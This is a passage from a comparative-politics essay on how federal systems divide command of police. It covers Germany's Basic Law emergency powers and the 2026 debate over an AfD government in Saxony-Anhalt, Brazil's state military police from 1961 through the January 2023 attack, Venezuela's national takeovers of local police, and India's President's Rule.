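West Germany adopted a new constitution, the Basic Law, in 1949. Its drafters thought a secure division of power between the federation and the states was essential to prevent another dictatorship, according to *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*. However, the study's statistics do not show that federations are safer in general. The states, or *Länder*, run most policing, while the Federal Police has limited tasks, such as guarding borders, railways and airports.

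West Germany had no army in 1949. It created one in the 1950s, and parliament set the main rules on using soldiers at home in the emergency laws of 1968. Under Article 87a, the army may act for purposes other than defence only where the Basic Law expressly permits it. The table lists the main exceptions and the two powers over a state's authorities and police.

| Article | Trigger | What the federal government may do | Who can end it |
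|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A natural disaster or very serious accident | Send soldiers to help the police if a state asks, or on its own initiative if more than one state is in danger | The Bundesrat can end a deployment the government ordered itself, which must in any case stop when the danger has passed |
| 37 (federal coercion) | A state fails in its duties under the Basic Law or another federal law | Take the "necessary measures" with the Bundesrat's consent, and give instructions to all states and their authorities | The article names nobody, but the state can sue in the Federal Constitutional Court |
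| 91 | Imminent danger to the existence or democratic order of the federation or a state, which the state is unwilling or unable to fight | Take command of that state's police and other states' police, and send in the Federal Police | The Bundesrat, at any time; the order must also end when the danger has passed |
| 87a, paragraph 4 | The same conditions as Article 91, if the police are also too weak | Use soldiers to support the police in protecting civilian property and fighting organised, armed insurgents | The Bundestag or the Bundesrat |

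The Bundestag is the elected parliament, and the Bundesrat consists of members of the state governments. No federal government has ever used Article 37, according to ZDFheute's *Frei*, a report by the public broadcaster ZDF.

### What the design repaired and left open

Papen needed only the president's signature to take over Prussia's government. Under the Basic Law the president has no comparable emergency power, and the chancellor needs the support of the Bundestag, which can replace him by electing a successor. To coerce a state, he must first win a majority in the Bundesrat, 35 of its 69 votes. He can take over state police without the Bundesrat's consent, but the other states can make him give them back. He can use the army only to support the police, and only after they have proved too weak, whereas on 20 July 1932 the army was used first.

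The rules also separate a state's breach of duty from a danger to public order, which Hindenburg's decree had combined. A chancellor can no longer use street violence as grounds for replacing a state cabinet that has broken no law. Most legal commentators think that even Article 37 lets a commissioner take over particular tasks only temporarily, and does not let the federal government permanently dismiss a state's ministers or dissolve its parliament. India's constitution does give its national government those powers.

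The federal government still judges for itself at first whether democracy is in danger and whether a state is "unwilling or unable" to defend it. Had these rules applied in 1932, it would have had command of the police in the decisive hours, before the Bundesrat could meet.

The Bundesrat's protection also depends on who governs the states. If one party held the chancellery and enough state governments, its Bundesrat members could approve coercion of the remaining states and decline to end a police takeover. The Basic Law makes a takeover like Papen's much harder, but it would not be very hard for a chancellor whose party is strong in the states. The Federal Constitutional Court can rule against a chancellor, but like its predecessor it has no police of its own.

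### When the state is the danger

The current German debate concerns the opposite problem, a state government that might attack the constitution while the federal government defends it. Deutschlandfunk's *Innenministerkonferenz* (2026) reports that domestic intelligence services in five states classify the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, as confirmed right-wing extremist. One of the five is Saxony-Anhalt in eastern Germany. The party disputes the label in court.

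On 6 September 2026 the AfD won 43.8 per cent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt. Infokava's *AfD could lead a German state for the first time* reports that this gave it 39 of the 83 seats, three short of a majority. The Christian Democrats (CDU), who had governed the state, fell from 37.1 per cent to 17.2 and won 15 seats. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left won eight each, and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), a party that split from the Left, won five. The AfD also finished first in 2026 in another eastern state, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, with more than 38 per cent.

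Saxony-Anhalt's parliament scheduled a secret vote for 8 December on making the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund premier. He needs 42 votes in either of the first two rounds. If both rounds fail, parliament must vote within 14 days on whether to dissolve itself. Without a dissolution, a third round follows at once, in which a simple majority of the votes cast is enough, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Siegmund und Angern treten an*. The BSW planned to abstain. If it did, and every other member outside the AfD voted against Siegmund, the third round would end in a 39–39 tie. As in Prussia in 1932, a caretaker cabinet stays in office until a premier is elected.

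An AfD state government would command the state's police and domestic intelligence office, and could see highly sensitive data, as taz's *Eine AfD-Regierung?* points out. Thuringia faced a similar situation in 1930, when Wilhelm Frick, the first Nazi to become a state minister, ran its interior ministry and tried to bring Nazis into the police. The Reich suspended its police subsidies to the state, and the two sides settled in court that December. Frick lost office in a no-confidence vote the following spring.

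The day after the Saxony-Anhalt election, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said his government would enforce the Basic Law there if necessary (Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum jetzt über Bundeszwang diskutiert wird* (2026)). Thorsten Frei, who leads the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, called federal coercion a last resort. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left are also open to using it, according to *SPD, Grüne und Linke offen für Bundeszwang in Sachsen-Anhalt*, a news agency report, although the Left thinks it would not be enough.

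An AfD election victory would not by itself justify federal coercion. *Frei droht möglicher AfD-Regierung in Sachsen-Anhalt mit Eingriff aus Berlin*, an article in the right-wing weekly *Junge Freiheit*, rightly notes that the state would first have to break a specific duty under federal law and could challenge the measures in the Constitutional Court.

The columnist Heribert Prantl expects federal coercion to fail against the AfD, and writes that lawyers have regarded the article allowing it as dead law (Prantl, in *Der „Bundeszwang“ wird gegen die AfD nicht funktionieren*). A practical reason to share his doubt is that if the federal government instructed Saxony-Anhalt's police and their minister ordered the opposite, officers would have to decide which order to follow. The federal government could send officers from elsewhere to back its instructions, but the state government would probably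 present that as a repeat of Papen's coup.

Stefanie Hubig, the federal justice minister, has asked officials in Saxony-Anhalt to object to unlawful orders from an AfD government, as Deutschlandfunk's *Hubig und Frei bringen "Bundeszwang" gegen mögliche Rechtsverstöße einer künftigen Landesregierung* (2026) reports. Her appeal depends on the courage of individual officials, which federal rules are meant to make less necessary.

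Withholding money may be more effective. Günter Krings, a senior Christian Democrat in the Bundestag, said in May that Saxony-Anhalt depends on transfers from the rest of the country. He suggested that Germany could tie such payments to the rule of law, as the European Union does (*Union und SPD warnen AfD vor Verfassungsbruch in Sachsen-Anhalt*). This would require new rules, and cuts would also hurt residents who voted against the AfD.

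Other measures withhold cooperation from a state, much as American states withhold it from Washington. The Bundestag has passed a bill that would limit intelligence-sharing with a state if cooperation threatened vital security interests. The standing conference of federal and state interior ministers has dropped its unanimity rule, so 13 of the 16 state ministers can now make a decision and a single AfD minister could not block it. dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum*, which describes both steps, also reports that the ministers left a proposed working group on banning the AfD off their official agenda because too few Christian Democrats supported it.

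Only the Constitutional Court can ban a party, at the request of the Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government. Many Christian Democrats want to wait for a Cologne court to decide whether the federal intelligence service may classify the whole AfD as extremist. In February 2026 that court largely granted the party's urgent application against the classification, and a hearing in the main case is due in March 2027. The Greens want a test by early 2027 of how well police and intelligence services could protect their data and sources from an AfD-led government (*Grüne fordern Stresstest für Sicherheitsbehörden vor AfD*).

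Restricting data protects the other states, but it does little for people in Saxony-Anhalt whom the state's own police might mistreat. To protect them, the federal government would have to use Article 37 or Article 91. Strengthening those powers now would also give a future federal government more power over the states, and the AfD hopes to win the next federal election in 2029.

### The four questions in Prussia and in Germany today

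1. Who commands the force? Severing commanded the Prussian police until 20 July 1932. Schleicher then took command in and around Berlin, and Papen's commissioner ran the police elsewhere in Prussia. Today each state's interior minister commands its police.
2. Who may lawfully take it over? In 1932 the president could transfer command by decree, and the court upheld that part of his action. Today the federal government can take command under Article 91, but the Bundesrat can end the takeover at any time.
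3. Who pays for it and supplies it? The states paid most of the cost of their police in 1932, with subsidies from the Reich, and they pay for their own police now. Saxony-Anhalt's dependence on transfers gives the other states and the federal government some influence over it.
4. Whose obedience decided the outcome? Severing and his colleagues chose not to give an order, so nobody tested the police. After that the police worked for whoever held the ministry, including Göring. In Saxony-Anhalt the answer would depend on officials and police officers who received conflicting orders from the state and the federation.

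## Brazil's state military police, from 1961 to the attack of January 2023

Severing gave up control of the Prussian police without ordering them to resist. In August 1961, the governor of Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, instead put his police on alert and dared the national government to remove him. He got most of what he wanted, largely because the general ordered to silence him changed sides.

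Brazil's 26 states and the Federal District, which contains the capital, Brasília, each have a military police force that answers to the governor. Its uniformed officers patrol the streets rather than police soldiers, and they serve in battalions with army-style ranks. A separate civil police investigates crimes. The military police have about 400,000 members altogether, almost two for every soldier on active service in the national army, which has a little over 200,000. American governors, by comparison, have one guardsman for every three active-duty troops.

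The military police's numerical advantage over the army is smaller than it looks, because their 400,000 members are divided among 27 forces under 27 governors and mostly carry pistols and rifles. The army is a single organisation with tanks and artillery.

### The Legality Campaign of 1961

President Jânio Quadros resigned on 25 August 1961 while his vice-president, João Goulart, was on an official visit to China. The constitution made Goulart president, but the army, navy and air force ministers distrusted his ties to the left. They announced that they would arrest him when he landed.

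Leonel Brizola, the governor of Rio Grande do Sul and Goulart's brother-in-law, decided to resist. According to *Campanha da Legalidade, Luta de Classes e Golpe de Estado* (2011), he put the Brigada Militar, the state's military police, on alert, and most state deputies, trade unionists and students supported him. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, reports that he gathered most of the force in the state capital, Porto Alegre, and requisitioned fuel and tyres. He took over a radio station and broadcast from the governor's palace, and stations elsewhere relayed his speeches. When the newspaper *Última Hora* printed a special edition supporting Goulart, its staff expected the army to stop the distribution, so the Brigada protected it, one of the newspaper's journalists recalled in an interview with IHU (2021), a Jesuit university institute.

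On 28 August the army's leaders ordered General José Machado Lopes, commander of the Third Army in the south, to silence Brizola, with an air attack on the palace if necessary. Sergeants at a nearby air base kept the aircraft on the ground. Brizola told his listeners that he had few soldiers and few weapons but would not leave. When Machado Lopes asked to see Brizola that day, Brizola's supporters feared that he was coming to depose the governor.

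Machado Lopes had come to say that the Third Army's generals had voted by majority to accept only a constitutional solution, which meant Goulart as president. IHU (2011) puts his command at 120,000 men, the largest force in the country, and the crowd outside the palace at about 100,000. The military ministers now faced civil war with their own best-placed army.

The Brigada could not have defeated 120,000 soldiers, but it made Brizola difficult to remove quietly. Papen had needed only a police chief and two officers to lead Severing out of his office, whereas Machado Lopes would have had to attack armed police in the middle of a crowd while Brizola described it on the radio. The delay also gave the generals time to see how much support Brizola had. Many officers believed that the army should uphold the constitutional succession, and in 1955 generals had used troops to protect a president-elect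 from a plot.

Brizola's resistance gave the generals more to lose by obeying the ministers, and they decided not to obey. This check depended on whether the generals followed orders, because a different majority among a handful of them would probably have ended the campaign.

Congress still gave the ministers a concession by changing the constitution so that a prime minister would run the government, and Goulart accepted the loss of power to avoid a civil conflict, according to Torres (2018). He took office on 7 September 1961 and recovered his full powers after a referendum in January 1963. A newspaper article, *Brizola e os 50 anos da Campanha da Legalidade de 1961* (2011), credits the campaign with postponing a military coup until 1964.

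In 1964 several state forces sided against Goulart. The governors of Minas Gerais, São Paulo and Guanabara (which then contained the city of Rio de Janeiro) supported the coup, and the Minas police joined the army's march on Rio. Rio Grande do Sul's new governor also backed the coup, so Brizola could no longer use the Brigada. Goulart went into exile without ordering anyone to fight. State police forces had helped protect his constitutional rights in 1961 and helped overthrow him in 1964, depending on who governed the states.

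### How the dictatorship put the police under the army

Brazil's national governments had good reason to fear these forces. In 1932 São Paulo's state troops led a revolt against the president and fought the national army for almost three months before surrendering. The 1934 constitution declared the state forces a reserve of the army, and a 1936 law denied them artillery, tanks and aircraft.

The military regime that took power in 1964 brought the state forces under much closer control. Decree-Law 667, of July 1969, kept them on the states' payrolls but put the army ministry in charge of supervising their organisation, training and weapons through an army inspectorate. An army officer would normally command each force, and a governor could appoint a commander only with the army minister's approval. A governor like Brizola would therefore normally have had to give his orders through an army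 officer. The regime had also ended direct elections for governor, so few governors would have wanted to defy it.

Direct elections for governor resumed in 1982, and civilians returned to national government in 1985. The 1988 constitution restored the governors' command of the military police, but Article 144 kept the police as "auxiliary forces and reserve of the Army". National law sets the general rules for their organisation, weapons and mobilisation, while governors appoint the commanders and direct daily work.

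The national government can also take over a state through federal intervention, which the president may decree for a limited list of reasons, including a grave threat to public order. The decree takes effect at once but must go to Congress within 24 hours, and Congress can reject it. Germany's chancellor, by contrast, needs the Bundesrat's consent before coercing a state.

President Michel Temer used this power in February 2018, when he put an army general, Walter Braga Netto, in charge of security in the state of Rio de Janeiro for the rest of the year. The governor had agreed, so the case is little evidence of how police would react to a hostile takeover. Braga Netto later became Jair Bolsonaro's running mate, and in 2025 the Supreme Court convicted both men of plotting a coup.

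The national government pays for the police in the Federal District, unlike in the states, because they guard the national capital. The district's governor still commands them.

### Bolsonaro and the governors

Bolsonaro, a former army captain and admirer of the dictatorship, won the presidency in 2018 with strong support among the lower ranks of the army and the police. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak examine his term in the Brazilian chapter of *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*. Of the 27 governors elected that year, thirteen were aligned with him, eight belonged to the opposition and six were unaffiliated. The aligned governors included those of São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Minas Gerais, three of the wealthiest states.

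The alliance soon weakened. João Doria, the governor of São Paulo, became a potential rival for the presidency. Wilson Witzel of Rio de Janeiro broke with Bolsonaro over the COVID-19 pandemic, before corruption charges led to his suspension from office in 2020. Most governors imposed restrictions on movement and business that the president opposed.

Álvarez Díaz, González and Nazareno argue in *The Last Check on Presidential Power?* that governors resist a centralising president to protect their own money and political autonomy, whether or not they care much about democracy. This is close to Madison's argument about ambition. The three expect resistance mainly where opposition governors outnumber the president's allies and run the larger states. Because Brazil did not meet that condition after the 2018 elections, much of the check on Bolsonaro came from allies who deserted him. Weak parties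 help to explain why they could. Bolsonaro's first coalition in Congress had 11 parties, he left his own party early in his term, and governors did not need his approval to have a career.

Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak also argue that federalism helped protect Brazil's elections, which national courts run. Bolsonaro could not easily capture the electoral court because the president appoints only two of its seven members, from names that the Supreme Court proposes. Changing those rules would have required a disciplined majority in Congress, which was hard to build because parties had strong local roots. The argument is plausible, but these are effects of a fragmented party system, and federalism is not the only feature of Brazilian politics that encourages fragmentation. Other features of the country's elections do too.

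### Police at the president's rallies

Governors controlled their police less firmly than they controlled policy. In February 2020 military police in the northeastern state of Ceará went on an illegal strike and occupied barracks, and killings in the state rose sharply. The governor belonged to a party opposed to President Bolsonaro. Bolsonaro sent soldiers to patrol the streets, but the head of the National Force, a national unit of officers borrowed from state police, publicly praised the strikers' courage.

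In 2021 and 2022 officers joined rallies for Bolsonaro, some of them directed against the Supreme Court, although the law forbade police to take part. In August 2021 a colonel who commanded about 5,000 officers in São Paulo state used social media to urge people to attend one of these rallies, and Governor Doria removed him from his post. That month 25 of the 27 governors issued a joint statement promising that the state police would act within constitutional and legal limits. Bolsonaro's allies in Congress had promoted bills that would have limited governors' power to choose and dismiss police commanders.

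The joint statement showed that most governors allied with the president wanted to keep control of their police, but not that the police would obey them. Governors do not usually need to announce that their officers will follow the law, so the statement itself suggested some doubt that they would.

After Bolsonaro narrowly lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, his supporters blocked highways across the country. The national highway police, who answered to Bolsonaro, were slow to clear them. The state military police were more willing to act against the president's supporters, and many state forces cleared the roads after Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court authorised them to do so, including on national roads. Governors allied with Bolsonaro also accepted the election result.

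The state police did not have to face the army. Bolsonaro discussed a coup with the heads of the armed forces, and the commanders of the army and the air force refused to join. In a recorded conversation that the federal prosecution service (MPF) quoted in court, one defendant in the coup trials complained that all the troops were willing and only the generals would not allow it. He was angry and making excuses for a failure, so his estimate of the troops' mood is worth little, but nobody tested it. If the generals had agreed, some governors would probably have ordered their police to resist, and officers who admired Bolsonaro would have had to choose between him and their governors.

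### The attack of 8 January 2023

Lula took office on 1 January 2023. Thousands of people who wanted the armed forces to remove him had been camping outside the army's headquarters in Brasília, and the army left them there. The army's press office told Correio Braziliense (2025) that no judge had declared the camp illegal or ordered its removal.

On Sunday 8 January the crowd marched to the square that holds Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, attacked the police and wrecked all three buildings. The Federal District's police, who were responsible for security in the square, had put too few officers there, and videos showed some of them standing by during the invasion.

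The governor, Ibaneis Rocha, had supported Bolsonaro in the election. His security secretary, Anderson Torres, had been Bolsonaro's justice minister and was in the United States that day. Prosecutors later said that Torres and the police command had known how dangerous the march was.

Lula, who was away from the capital, decreed a federal intervention that afternoon. It covered only the Federal District's public security, lasted until 31 January, and put a civilian, Ricardo Cappelli of the justice ministry, in charge of the police. Lula later said he had refused to issue a law-and-order decree instead, which would have sent in the army, because it would have handed control to the generals. Police cleared the buildings by the end of the day, and Congress approved the intervention within two days.

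The takeover left Rocha in office, but that night Moraes suspended him for 90 days. A large majority of the court confirmed the order, and Moraes let him return early, in March. Rocha had condemned the violence and accepted the election result. In the Prussian case of 1932, the court reviewed the president's removal of a state government afterward and left him in control of the police. In Brazil, a judge ordered the governor's suspension, at first without hearing him. The emergency may have justified this, but governors who rely on the Supreme Court for protection also have to accept that a single justice can suspend them.

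### The police commanders on trial

In August 2023 federal police arrested seven senior officers of the district's military police, including its commander, Klepter Rosa Gonçalves. He had been deputy commander on the day of the attack and became commander during the federal intervention, as the news site Congresso em Foco noted. Cappelli had taken control of the police within hours, but he had to choose the force's new commander from officers he barely knew.

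Prosecutors relied on the videos and on messages in which senior officers expressed resentment of the election result, and they alleged that the command had deliberately held officers back (Congresso em Foco). Moraes denied that there had been an intelligence failure. He wrote that the police had correctly monitored the risk of an attack, and he blamed "ideological contamination" of the command (Congresso em Foco).

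In December 2025 a four-member Supreme Court panel unanimously convicted five of the seven defendants and sentenced each to 16 years in prison. Those Moraes voted to convict included Gonçalves and Fábio Augusto Vieira, the commander on the day (Correio Braziliense, 2025). The five began serving their sentences on 11 March 2026, after appeals (Correio Braziliense, *PMs condenados por 8/1 na prisão*, 2026). The force then asked the court how to dismiss them, because lawyers disagree about whether a criminal conviction can strip a military police officer of his rank. In April Moraes ordered the force to declare their posts vacant at once (Migalhas, a legal news site).

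The severe sentence of sixteen years for failing to act gives other commanders a strong reason not to stand by during another attack. But the court imposed it almost three years after the attack, and only because the coup had failed. An officer who expects a coup to succeed has less reason to fear a court that the new rulers would control.

### When the police prefer the president

When Brasília was attacked, Lula was already president and the officers sympathised with Bolsonaro, whom he had defeated, so this was not a case of state police helping a president against a governor. It still shows a weakness in the Madisonian argument, which depends on a state's armed men sharing the state's loyalties. Separate command protects against a national executive only if officers care more about their governor's orders than about national politics.

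It is doubtful that governors could rely on Brazil's military police to check a president. The police resemble the army in ranks, discipline and training, and the constitution calls them the army's reserve. Their members follow national politics on social media, and many saw Bolsonaro as one of their own. A governor can serve at most eight years in a row, while an officer may serve for thirty. A governor can dismiss a disloyal colonel, as Doria did, but cannot easily dismiss thousands of sergeants, and in Ceará the lower ranks rebelled.

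The strongest evidence on the other side is that few officers acted on these sympathies. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak conclude that the police did not seriously threaten the conduct or outcome of the 2022 election, and that few officers joined the protests after it. The Federal District is also an unusual place to draw lessons from, since its police guard national buildings, are paid for by the national government, and in 2023 answered to a governor and security secretary from Bolsonaro's side. The danger would be greatest where a governor opposed the president and the police did not, as in parts of the northeast during Bolsonaro's term, but no confrontation occurred there.

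Congress has since tried to separate the police from party politics. In November 2023 the Senate passed a national law on the military police that bars members from joining parties or attending political demonstrations in uniform or armed (Brasil de Fato). Bolsonaro's government had sent the bill to Congress, and Lula's supported it. The law makes visible partisanship easier to punish but does not change officers' opinions.

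Those opinions matter again after the 2026 election. On 25 October Lula beat Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, by 51.78 per cent to 48.22 (MercoPress, *Lula wins Brazil’s presidency for a fourth time*, 2026). Flávio had promised during the campaign to respect the result, but he refused to concede and asked for it to be annulled (PBS News, *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results*, 2026). Lula is due to begin his new term on 5 January 2027.

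### The security amendment of December 2026

Lula's government has meanwhile enlarged the national role in policing. On 3 December 2026 Congress enacted Constitutional Amendment 142, mainly to fight organised crime. *Promulgada emenda constitucional que fortalece a segurança pública*, a report by the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, says the amendment adds to the constitution the Unified Public Security System, which has linked national, state and city forces since 2018. Article 144 now requires the forces to work "in a regime of federative cooperation" (*Congresso promulga Emenda com novo pacto federativo para a segurança* (2026)).

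The Federal Police gain a clearer mandate against gangs and militias that operate across state lines. The national highway police may now patrol national railways and waterways and help state police if a governor asks (Buss, *Com Lula e Alckmin, Congresso promulga PEC da Segurança Pública*, 2026). Cities may create their own police. Lula also signed an act creating a separate security ministry, meant to bring together the Federal Police, the highway police, the national prison police and the National Force (iG, *PEC da Segurança é promulgada pelo Congresso; veja mudanças*, 2026).

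Opposition governors had objected that the proposal gave the national government too much power (Correio Braziliense (2026)). The government's first draft tried to reassure them by stating that national coordination did not limit the governors' authority over the police, in a clause quoted by the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros (2025), a lawyers' association. The Chamber of Deputies rewrote the text in March 2026, and the Senate passed it on 3 November by 73 votes to none and then 75 to none (Jornal do Comércio's *Senado aprova, em 2º turno, PEC da Segurança, por unanimidade* (2026)). Davi Alcolumbre, the president of Congress, said the states keep command of their police.

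He is probably right about command, but a president can gain influence over policing without it. If the states' databases feed a national system, a governor who wants to stop cooperating has less to withhold. The highway police are also an awkward choice for wider powers. On the day of the 2022 runoff, they stopped buses in the northeast, where Lula was strongest, and the Supreme Court later convicted their former director for his part in the coup plot. A future president could appoint another director like him. But the amendment requires the national government to pass on half of certain security funds to the states, which should make it harder for a president to punish a governor by cutting off police money.

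### The four questions in Brazil

1. Who commands the force? The governors command the military police, as Brizola did in 1961. Between 1969 and the return of democracy, army officers or commanders whom the army had approved ran them. On 8 January 2023 command in the Federal District passed from Rocha to Cappelli.
2. Who may lawfully take it over? The president may, by federal intervention, unless Congress rejects the decree. The army can also claim the police as its reserve when the national government mobilises them under national law.
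3. Who pays for it and supplies it? The states pay their own police, with some national funds, and the national government regulates their weapons. It pays for the Federal District's police outright, which did not secure their protection in 2023.
4. Whose obedience decided the outcome? In 1961 the Third Army's generals decided it by disobeying their ministers, after the Brigada had obeyed Brizola. In 2022 the army and air force commanders refused to join a coup. On 8 January 2023 the Federal District's police command failed to protect the government, and the same force cleared the buildings once the president had put someone else in charge.

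## Venezuela and India: replacing or starving the states

Brazil's governors still command their police. In Venezuela, over fifteen years, Presidents Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro took police forces away from opposition mayors and governors without a battle between state and national forces. India's states still command about two million police officers, but the national government can dismiss the ministers who direct them, and in 2019 it abolished a state.

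In *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak attribute both cases to the states controlling too little and the national leader's party governing too many of them.

### Elected governors without their own money

Venezuela has long called itself a federation, but until 1989 the president appointed the state governors. Reforms between 1989 and 1993 let voters elect governors and mayors, and many cities then set up their own police. The national government kept the courts, the prosecutors and the electoral authority, and it still supplied almost all of the states' revenue.

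Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, became president in 1999. Birkbeck's *Venezuela*, a criminologist's 2009 survey of the police, puts state forces at about 50,000 officers and city forces at 11,000. The National Guard, the national government's military force for crowd control, had 33,000. The governors' larger numbers gave them little advantage, because their officers belonged to 23 separate forces and most governors were Chávez's allies.

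| Date | Method | What the national government did | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | Appointment | Replaced the Caracas police chief | Officers rejected the first replacement, and the Supreme Court ordered the force's return |
| 2002–2003 | Disarmament | Removed weapons from the Caracas police and inspected those of two opposition states | Court orders, which soldiers followed late |
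| Mid-2000s | Courts | Enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 to 32 judges and appointed allies | Little, because Chávez's supporters controlled the legislature |
| 2008–2009 | Parallel force | Took over the Caracas police, then created a national police | None from the mayor, an ally |
| 2009 | Money and a parallel authority | Gave most of the next mayor's budget and powers to an appointee | Protests and an appeal to the Organization of American States |
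| 2014–2017 | Takeover | Put state and city forces under national officials | A bill to end the takeovers, and one governor's call to disobey |
| December 2017 | Abolition | Abolished the metropolitan mayoralty | None that had any effect, as the mayor had already fled abroad |

### The Caracas police in 2002

Alfredo Peña won the 2000 election for metropolitan mayor of Caracas as an ally of Chávez but soon became an opponent. He commanded the Metropolitan Police, which had about 9,000 officers according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Takeover of Police Halted* (2002), though some later estimates are much higher.

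On 11 April 2002 police under opposition command escorted a huge march against Chávez towards the presidential palace, while the National Guard sided with his supporters. Shooting killed 23 people, and military officers briefly removed Chávez from power. According to Cedeño's *Police Work in Decentralized Governments in Venezuela*, the experience taught Chávez that police controlled by the opposition could threaten his rule. Cedeño later worked for the metropolitan council, so he is not a neutral witness, but Chávez's actions over the next year fit this account.

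In October about 300 officers began a strike over unpaid wages and occupied police premises. A judge ordered them out. When the government finally told the National Guard to enforce the order, the guardsmen sided with the strikers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's political crisis pits soldiers against police*. Peña claimed the government had invented the dispute as an excuse to take over his police.

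At 3 a.m. on 16 November, the interior minister arrived at police headquarters with a large force of guardsmen and a decree suspending the police chief, Henry Vivas. The ministry relied on a 2001 decree meant to coordinate forces responding to the same incident. Fox News' *Venezuelan President Tries to Takes Control of Police* reported that Vivas said only the mayor could dismiss him. His replacement resigned on national television twelve hours later, admitting that most of the rank and file did not support him.

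For half a day, separate command worked as Madison had hoped. The government then posted soldiers around police stations, named a new police chief and began removing weapons. The police radio network stopped working. When opposition groups marched against the takeover, motorcycle officers had orders to patrol on foot, without weapons.

On 13 December an administrative court ordered the government to return Peña's weapons, patrol cars and operations centre. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Venezuelan crisis intensifies* reports his claim that the soldiers responded by confiscating more pistols. Five days after the court's order, the Supreme Court ordered the government to give the force back.

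The government complied with the ruling on 13 January 2003, after another military search. The soldiers took 1,712 shotguns, 581 submachine guns, 14 rifles and 5,000 rounds of ammunition, according to the criminologist Gabaldón's *Policía y seguridad ciudadana en Venezuela entre 2002 y 2004*. Birkbeck found that soldiers remained at police posts until at least August. The ruling restored the mayor's legal command over a force that had lost many of its weapons and much of its ability to operate.

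The army also inspected the weapons of the state police in Zulia and Carabobo, whose governors were prominent opponents of Chávez. Gabaldón thinks the government probably had in mind Slovenia, whose police had helped it break away from Yugoslavia. Nobody in Venezuela was trying to secede, but the government could see that local police might matter in a wider confrontation.

### Taking the police and the money

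Peña gave up his bid for re-election in October 2004, and Juan Barreto, an ally of Chávez, won the mayoralty. The opposition kept only two governorships that year. In January 2008 Barreto asked the national government to take over the Metropolitan Police, saying it was using up a quarter of his budget. The government agreed within days, so Barreto's election led to national control of a force that soldiers had failed to secure in 2002.

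The opposition won the mayoralty back that November, but the new mayor, Antonio Ledezma, no longer had a police force. In April 2009 the National Assembly created a Capital District under an official whom Chávez appointed. Ledezma lost his responsibilities for health and education and his remaining role in policing, which left him little more than a coordinator of district mayors, according to the Taipei Times (2009). The Miami Herald reported that the legislature had cut his budget by 96 per cent.

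Ledezma could not replace the money. The metropolitan mayoralty had no power to raise taxes, as the opposition blog Caracas Chronicles (2002) had explained. Maracaibo, another opposition city, had its own taxes but relied on nationally controlled bodies to pay or collect some of them. Several stopped doing so, and city officials expected revenue to fall 25 per cent short, according to a leaked US embassy report, WikiLeaks' *Cable 09CARACAS1434* (2009). Chávez's government also cut transfers to all states in a budget revision that year, and officials in the opposition states of Miranda and Carabobo expected to lose 27 or 28 per cent of their budgets.

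The government created the Bolivarian National Police in 2009 and closed the Metropolitan Police. From 2014 the interior ministry began taking over other city and state forces. After the opposition won the National Assembly in 2015, it passed a bill to end these interventions. Maduro, who had succeeded Chávez in 2013, referred the bill to the Supreme Court instead of signing it, and the takeovers continued. In June 2017 the ministry took over the Miranda police during mass protests. Governor Henrique Capriles urged officers to disobey any order that violated the constitution, according to Q Costa Rica's *Venezuela ministry takes over police in opposition state*, but he did not regain control.

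On 15 October 2017 opposition candidates won five governorships. Three days later the ministry ordered the takeover of the police in all five states. It appointed new directors for 180 days, extendable by 90, and let boards of three officials collect every weapon and occupy police buildings, according to Diario de Los Andes. Four of the governors took office after swearing an oath before a constituent assembly that Maduro's supporters controlled. The fifth, Juan Pablo Guanipa of Zulia, refused, and the assembly ordered a new election, according to Fox News' *Venezuela governor-elect removed for refusing to take oath* (2017).

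Maduro then appointed "protectors" with their own funds alongside the opposition governors, repeating at state level what Chávez had done to Ledezma. According to official results, his party won 23 of 24 governorships in May 2025. When US forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, almost no governor was left who could have challenged the ruling party.

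### The case for the Venezuelan takeovers

The Metropolitan Police had a bad record. Human Rights Watch counted 40 to 60 deaths in the unrest after Chávez's removal in 2002 and reported that security forces, including the Metropolitan Police, were believed responsible for most of them. Alex Main, a government supporter, argued in *Alfredo Peña's Little Army* (2002) that the takeover of the force was necessary.

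The case for reform grew stronger in 2006, when kidnappers murdered three boys and their chauffeur and Metropolitan Police officers were implicated in the kidnapping. Birkbeck reports that when a government commission then surveyed the public, 28 per cent thought police officers would probably commit a crime against them. Fewer than a quarter thought state and city forces did a good job, while 51 per cent approved of the National Guard. Even Caracas Chronicles conceded that the metropolitan government had never worked well.

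These complaints justify reform and make some national supervision of local police reasonable, but they do not explain why the ministry said it had found massive abuses in exactly the five states that the opposition had just won. The national force that replaced local police was no safer. In 2019 the UN human rights office called on Venezuela to dissolve the FAES, a special unit of the national police, because of its killings.

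### India's power to dismiss a state government

Indian governors, unlike those in the Americas, are mostly ceremonial appointees of the national government. An elected chief minister runs each state and its police. Under Article 356 of the constitution, the president, acting for the national cabinet, can take over a state's government when it cannot be run according to the constitution. The president usually acts on a report from the governor.

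Such a takeover, known as President's Rule, is more drastic than anything in Germany's federal coercion clause. It removes the state's ministers and gives its lawmaking powers to the national parliament. Both houses must approve it within two months and renew it every six months, for up to three years, with stricter conditions after the first year.

India's national governments used their power to impose direct rule on states about 100 times between 1950 and March 1994. Some uses were in response to violence or a state government's real loss of its majority, but others were plainly partisan. In 1977 a new national government dismissed nine state governments run by the defeated Congress party, and the Supreme Court declined to stop it. Congress returned to power in 1980 and dismissed nine state governments run by its opponents.

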